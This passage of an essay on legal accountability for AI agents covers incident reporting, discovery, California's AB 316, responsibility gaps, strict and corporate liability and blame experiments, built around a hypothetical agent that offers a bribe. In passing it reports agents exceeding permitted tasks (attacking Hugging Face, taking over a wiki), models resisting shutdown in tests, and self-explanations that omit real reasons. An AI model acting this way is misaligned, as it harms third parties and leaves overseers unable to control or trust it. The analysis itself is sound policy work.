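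Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This would help preserve models for testing. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will presumably have little effect until the postponed classification rules apply.

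The companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed after its agents took over a little-used German wiki. Nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed, so Hennis doubts that the law required a report. He suggests that filing was easier because OpenAI had signed a code of practice whose signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

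Besides demanding a report, the European Commission can ask a model's developer for documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and request access to the model and its source code, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The software company in the bribery case could complain to the AI Office about the laboratory, but neither the company nor the sales manager would have an automatic right to see what the Commission found.

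In the United States, California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour limit. Both laws target catastrophic risks, so they probably wouldn't cover a bribe.

### Discovery and the Tesla case

American claimants usually get records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. They can also subpoena evidence from companies outside the case, so the furniture firm's opponent could ask the laboratory for training records without suing it. Judges can refuse demands disproportionate to the dispute and order the lawyers to keep trade secrets confidential.

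If a company loses electronic evidence it should have preserved, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can also tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. European judges applying the new directive don't have to find such intent before they presume a defect, though the directive leaves other sanctions to national law.

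*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much one record can matter. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Tesla said it didn't have important data from the crash, but an expert for the victims' side recovered evidence from the car's computer that the car had sent the data to Tesla. The company then found the data on its servers.

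The data helped the victims' lawyers show what the car had detected before the crash. They also argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about 243 million dollars. The lawyers needed a record of what the car had detected and done, and evidence of what Tesla could have done differently. They didn't have to explain how Autopilot's neural network turned camera images into driving decisions.

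### Can a company blame the AI?

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule, introduced by the bill AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. In a California court, neither the furniture firm nor the laboratory could escape liability by saying that the agent had thought of the bribe by itself.

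Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Its power is limited, however, because defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The laboratory could admit that its model offered the bribe and still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected it. The claimant would have to answer that argument under California's ordinary rule, which the California Legislature summarised while considering the bill, and which holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care or skill.

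AB 316 also gives claimants no new access to records. As the California Legislature noted in the bill, the state already requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. A general description of the data might help a lawyer decide what to request in discovery, but it is unlikely to lead her to a particular memoir.

### Which rules require an explanation of the model?

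Most of these rules ask what people did, what the system did, or both. Only a few ask for reasons.

| Rule | What people must show or hand over | Must anyone explain the model's inner workings? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careless act or omission that caused foreseeable harm | No, though an explanation may help to prove causation |
| Bribery and similar crimes | The act, and the defendant's intention | No, but without one it is harder to infer intention from what the system did |
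| EU product liability | A defect, damage and a causal link, sometimes presumed | No, though the manufacturer may need one to rebut a presumption |
| California's AB 316 | Nothing new | No |
| Logging and incident reports | Records of events, and notice of serious incidents | No, though investigators may look for one |
| Tests of the reasons for a decision | Why the decision-maker acted | Sometimes, if the decision depended on the model |
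| Right to an explanation under the AI Act | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not in full |

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them and that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. A rejected job applicant, for example, could ask the employer what part the system played and what mattered most in the decision. The employer would have to give a clear and meaningful account of the main elements, though it wouldn't have to explain the weights. With an opaque system, it may not know whether its account is true. The European Commission acknowledges in its *AI Act* overview that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action. The employer could test the system by changing one detail of the application at a time, as Collier did at St George's, and report which changes would have got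 the applicant an interview.

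## Who should answer when no person can be singled out?

Suppose the court obtains every record it orders, and the experts still can't say whose mistake led to the bribe. The buyer, the head of purchasing, the software company and the laboratory all contributed, and each has a decent explanation for their actions. The sales manager lost two months' wages during the supplier's inquiry and wants somebody to answer for the offer.

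In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would make this a general problem. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave, so Matthias concluded that they can't be morally responsible or liable for it. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

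In an interview on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Ryan Calo says that the victim of a driverless car crash can sue the manufacturer over a defective product. But criminal courts look for intent and civil courts for foreseeability, so a robot that does something nobody intended or foresaw might leave "a victim with no perpetrator".

### Is there really a gap?

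The simplest reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for harm without predicting its details, like the zoo manager in Gless and colleagues' example. Some philosophers go further and think that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. The buyer, the head of purchasing and the laboratory's engineers could each bear some responsibility for the bribe, and the hard part would be deciding how much. Others argue that a machine has no right to act freely and has only the freedom its user lends it, so the user accepts responsibility before the machine does anything. The buyer would then have to answer for the bribe even if a contractor had hidden the idea in the training data. That might be tolerable if she only had to pay compensation and could reclaim it from the contractor, but it would be a poor reason to call her corrupt.

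Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate several problems that the phrase "responsibility gap" can cover. They take Matthias's problem to be one of culpability, the risk that nobody can fairly be blamed. They distinguish it from gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain a decision, and in active responsibility, where people don't see preventing harm as their job. The replies to Matthias work well against the idea that nobody should have to pay, but less well against the idea that nobody deserves blame, because sometimes everyone has been careful, as were the two programmers whose code combined to steer a car into people in striped shirts.

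### Nobody found, or nobody at fault

Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* gives two reasons why investigators may fail to trace a robot's harmful act to a person's fault: many people contribute to the system, and the system can teach itself. Having many contributors mostly creates a gap in knowledge, in which somebody is at fault but investigators can't find out who. The public was in this position when xAI blamed an unnamed employee for Grok's posts about South Africa. Self-teaching can also create a gap in fault, in which investigators know what everyone did and nobody did anything wrong.

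These gaps call for different remedies. Pressuring witnesses may close a gap in knowledge, because a colleague may know who edited the prompt. If there is no culprit, pressure is useless, and the remaining question is who should bear the loss. An investigator often can't tell which gap she faces. If the furniture firm has deleted its logs, a bribe that somebody ordered looks much like one that nobody could have foreseen, so a guilty company has a strong incentive to claim that its AI's behavior can't be explained.

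### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under the EU's product rules, a victim still has to establish a defect, sometimes with the help of a presumption. Under a purer form of strict liability, the sales manager would have to prove only that the agent sent the offer and that the offer led to the lost wages, so nobody would have to investigate the memoirs, the mailbox or the rewards.

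The main argument for applying this rule to opaque systems is that a company usually knows more than a court about how to make its product safer. Suppose one negotiation in 2,000 causes a loss of 10,000 euros, an average of 5 euros per negotiation. An extra check costing 1 euro per negotiation would halve the risk, saving 2.50 euros. Under a negligence rule, the software company might skip the check because victims are unlikely to learn that it was possible. If the company has to pay for all the harm, the check saves it money whether or not any outsider knows about it.

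Lawmakers would have to decide which company pays. The furniture firm is easy to find, because its name is on the email, and it decides what the agent may do without approval. But only the laboratory can retrain the model. It can also spread the cost over all its customers, though it has little control over what they ask their agents to do. One solution is to let the victim claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost, as the EU's product rules do.

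Strict liability gives companies reasons both to keep logs of what their AI agents do and to avoid keeping them. Companies need logs to prevent further losses and to recover money from each other. But proof that they were careful no longer helps them against the victim, while a log showing that their agent took the harmful action could help the victim win. Lawmakers who impose strict liability would therefore also have to require logs, or let judges presume that any missing logs would have counted against the company.

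A compensation fund would let victims recover money without identifying a defendant. Gless and colleagues mention proposals for a private fund to pay people harmed by robots, or for insurance systems with the same purpose. In Britain, insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which similarly compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A victim of an anonymous agent such as MJ Rathbun could claim from an AI fund without first finding the agent's operator.

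A fund that paid regardless of fault would give companies little reason to hide their logs, but also little reason to keep them. If every company paid the same fee, careful ones would subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge more to companies with many claims and refuse to cover those without complete logs, as a home insurer may require good locks. Even so, it would not need to find out whether somebody at the furniture firm had ordered the bribe, which would benefit anyone who had.

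Abbott and Sarch would rather make modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps expand civil liability, than punish AI. This seems sensible when no person is at fault, since punishment has no obvious target but the victim has still suffered a loss.

### Convicting the company

In some countries, courts can convict a company without identifying the employee who committed the crime. American courts have long held companies liable for crimes their employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. Gless and colleagues also describe a Swiss rule for offences committed in the course of a company's business. If nobody can trace the offence to an individual because the company was badly run, a court can fine the company up to five million francs.

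Under the Swiss rule, a prosecutor doesn't have to name the culprit but must still show that there was one. The rule also gives companies a strong reason to keep edit histories and login records, since a company that can identify the culprit avoids this charge. But a company might blame a junior employee to save itself, so a court should expect better evidence than xAI gave the public.

If no person at the furniture firm committed an offence, these rules leave nothing to attribute to the firm. Weigend therefore considers whether courts should treat a company's robots like its employees. Otherwise, he notes, companies might be tempted to escape criminal liability by replacing people with robots. But he rejects automatic guilt whenever a robot does harm, because it would discourage useful technology and fit badly with European ideas of criminal justice.

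Weigend would instead limit liability to companies that control the robot, benefit from its work and could have avoided the harm with proper care. Following the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, he defines control as the power to design an algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. His special rule would apply only when nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular human source, for instance because several causes combined or even experts can't explain it.

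Under this rule, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company supervised its agent badly and that better supervision would have prevented the bribe, but she wouldn't have to name an individual or explain the model's weights. The company's test results and approval records would be its defence, so it would have a better reason to keep them than under strict liability. It would also have a reason to avoid writing down any warning it meant to ignore.

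Weigend doesn't settle which company should answer when several qualify. Here, all three have some control over the agent and some benefit from it. The furniture firm can switch it off and wants the discount, the software company can modify it and collects a subscription, and the laboratory can retrain the model and charges for its use. Critics of corporate punishment add that shareholders, creditors and staff who did nothing wrong bear the fine.

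### Hu's case for convicting the robot

Hu would let courts convict a robot if it can make moral decisions, act on them and explain its reasons. She argues that a conviction publicly condemns the wrong and may ease the victim's emotional harm. Condemning the robot matters most when no human is at fault, because there is then nobody else to condemn.

In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini explains Hu's view that when a sanction threatens something people depend on, those who are not at fault would tend to cooperate with investigators and so point to those who are. If a court could order the purchasing agent out of service, for example, the software company would lose a product, and engineers who had done nothing wrong might reveal that a colleague had knowingly rewarded dishonest negotiations. Hu also expects manufacturers and users to add safeguards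 in advance to avoid sanctions on their robots.

Corporate prosecutions show how this can work. American federal prosecutors can treat a company more leniently if it identifies the individuals involved and hands over evidence against them. But Weigend thinks companies are unlikely to help the police actively. Both views may be right, because a company has little reason to speak until it expects a conviction and can reduce the penalty by cooperating. Hu's proposal would need to offer similar leniency. If the court will scrap the agent whatever the engineers say, they gain nothing by naming the colleague responsible.

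The argument also depends on somebody knowing the truth. It could apply to finding the author of an instruction about private fees, but hardly to finding the cause of OpenAI's goblins, because nobody at the company knew the cause until its researchers examined the training data.

Hu answers the objection that robots have no intentions by comparing them to companies. On one philosophical account, a company acts intentionally when it acts for reasons that come from its own policies and decision procedures. She thinks a robot's moral algorithms, which reflect its trainers' views, can likewise provide the reasons for its actions. She also argues that convicting the robot would not be redundant, because its makers would usually be guilty only of failing to prevent the harm and sometimes would not be guilty of anything.

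Giannini finds a tension in Hu's proposal. One reason to write special criminal rules for robots is that they can do things no human would think of, but Hu would also punish manufacturers and trainers who fail to prevent such things. Hu doesn't explain how that could be fair.

### Do today's systems meet her conditions?

Current AI agents act without a person approving every step. They can also make choices that look like moral decisions. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their task didn't permit it but went ahead anyway. But a model may behave well in one run and badly in the next, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the British cybersecurity test, so it is hard to say that its conduct expresses a settled moral view.

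Hu's condition about communicating reasons is the hardest to apply. Language models explain themselves fluently, but their explanations often omit what influenced their answers. Today's systems often fail the condition if it requires a robot's real reasons, but almost every chatbot meets it if any plausible explanation is enough.

Giannini's proposed punishments also fit language models badly. She lists destroying the robot, rewriting its moral algorithms, keeping it out of use, and taking a fine from an insurance fund. A language model has no separate moral algorithm to rewrite, and retraining the whole model may only hide the problem. Destroying the weights would also destroy the best evidence of who had taught the model to offer bribes, so a court would at least have to keep a sealed copy.

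The court would also have to decide what counts as the robot. If it means the furniture firm's agent, with its own memory and prompt, the software company could replace it in minutes, and the punishment would barely affect the company. Punishing the model itself would put more pressure on the people who know what happened, but most of the harm would fall on thousands of other customers, who don't know what happened and whose agents never offered a bribe.

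Gless and colleagues object more fundamentally that a robot can't understand punishment. It owns no property, so somebody else pays its fine. Destroying it might look like an execution to a human observer but would mean nothing to a machine with no will to live. They also argue that an entity without a conscience can't respond to blame.

They wrote this in 2016 and thought the position might change. They suggested that people could in some sense blame a robot that recognised its own actions as undesirable. Today's models can describe an action as wrong, and some have resisted shutdown in tests. But researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated this resistance by clarifying the instructions, so the resistance is weak evidence that a model has a will to live. The objection still seems right about retribution, but it has less force against Hu's argument about identifying culprits, which requires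 only that the sanction matter to the people around the robot.

Comforting the victim is a separate aim. Giannini describes Christina Mulligan's argument that the law should let victims take revenge on robots, perhaps by handing the robot over to them, and that a victim might be justified in hitting it with a baseball bat. The sales manager could not hit a set of weights on a server, and might reasonably prefer receiving the wages to taking revenge.

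### Would blaming the machine protect its makers?

Prosecutors and the public might lose interest in a robot's makers once a court had named the robot as the culprit, even if convicting it didn't legally absolve them. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo that found that people who see more of a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

The results of their own experiments with the bank-hacking story were more complicated. In the experiment that included a developer, 159 participants each read one of two versions. In one, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system to beat its competitors despite discovering in testing that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the user asked the system only to "generate money quickly" and then went grocery shopping, and the developer had not carried out proper security tests.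 Participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

| Average rating | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User ordered the hacking** | | | |
| Caused the loss | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Deserves blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Could foresee the loss | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| Loss likely without this party | 59 | 24 | 29 |
| **User made a vague request** | | | |
| Caused the loss | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Deserves blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
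| Could foresee the loss | 25 | 61 | 62 |
| Loss likely without this party | 57 | 19 | 28 |

When the request was vague, participants blamed the AI heavily but blamed the developer even more. In the earlier experiment, which had no developer in the story, the average blame score was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Only the user's score was significantly lower when the story included a developer. So people don't seem to divide a fixed amount of blame between a machine and its maker, at least when they have just read that the maker was careless.

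Ignorance also did little to reduce the developer's blame. Participants rated its blame at 78 when it had ignored a warning and 82 when it hadn't tested properly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stories also differed in what the user did, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a company that avoids testing so that it can plead ignorance may not persuade jurors.

People judged humans more harshly than machines for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI made the vague request and a man decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the man 94 for blame, while an AI that made the same decision had scored 74. They gave the AI that made the request 26, while a human who made the same request had scored 50.

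In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. After the vague request, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system, even though the user had done essentially the same thing. A lawyer for the furniture firm might therefore try to draw blame away from people by describing its agent as a team of separate programs.

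Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible even when an AI chooses how to reach its goal. This is good evidence about how people assign blame, but Matthias's claim was about whether such blame is justified. The developers in the study's stories were also plainly at fault, so the stories don't describe a case where no one is at fault.

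One of the earlier stories comes closer. The user only tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of raising money for a campaign, and the AI decides by itself to seek influence and hack the bank. Participants gave this man a blame rating of 49, almost the same as the man who had asked for money quickly. None of the experiments included a trainer, but this result suggests that people may be blamed when an AI system happens to pick up their words. A jury that learned who had written "Thanks for looking after Pavel" might blame that person for the bribe simply because there was a name on the email.
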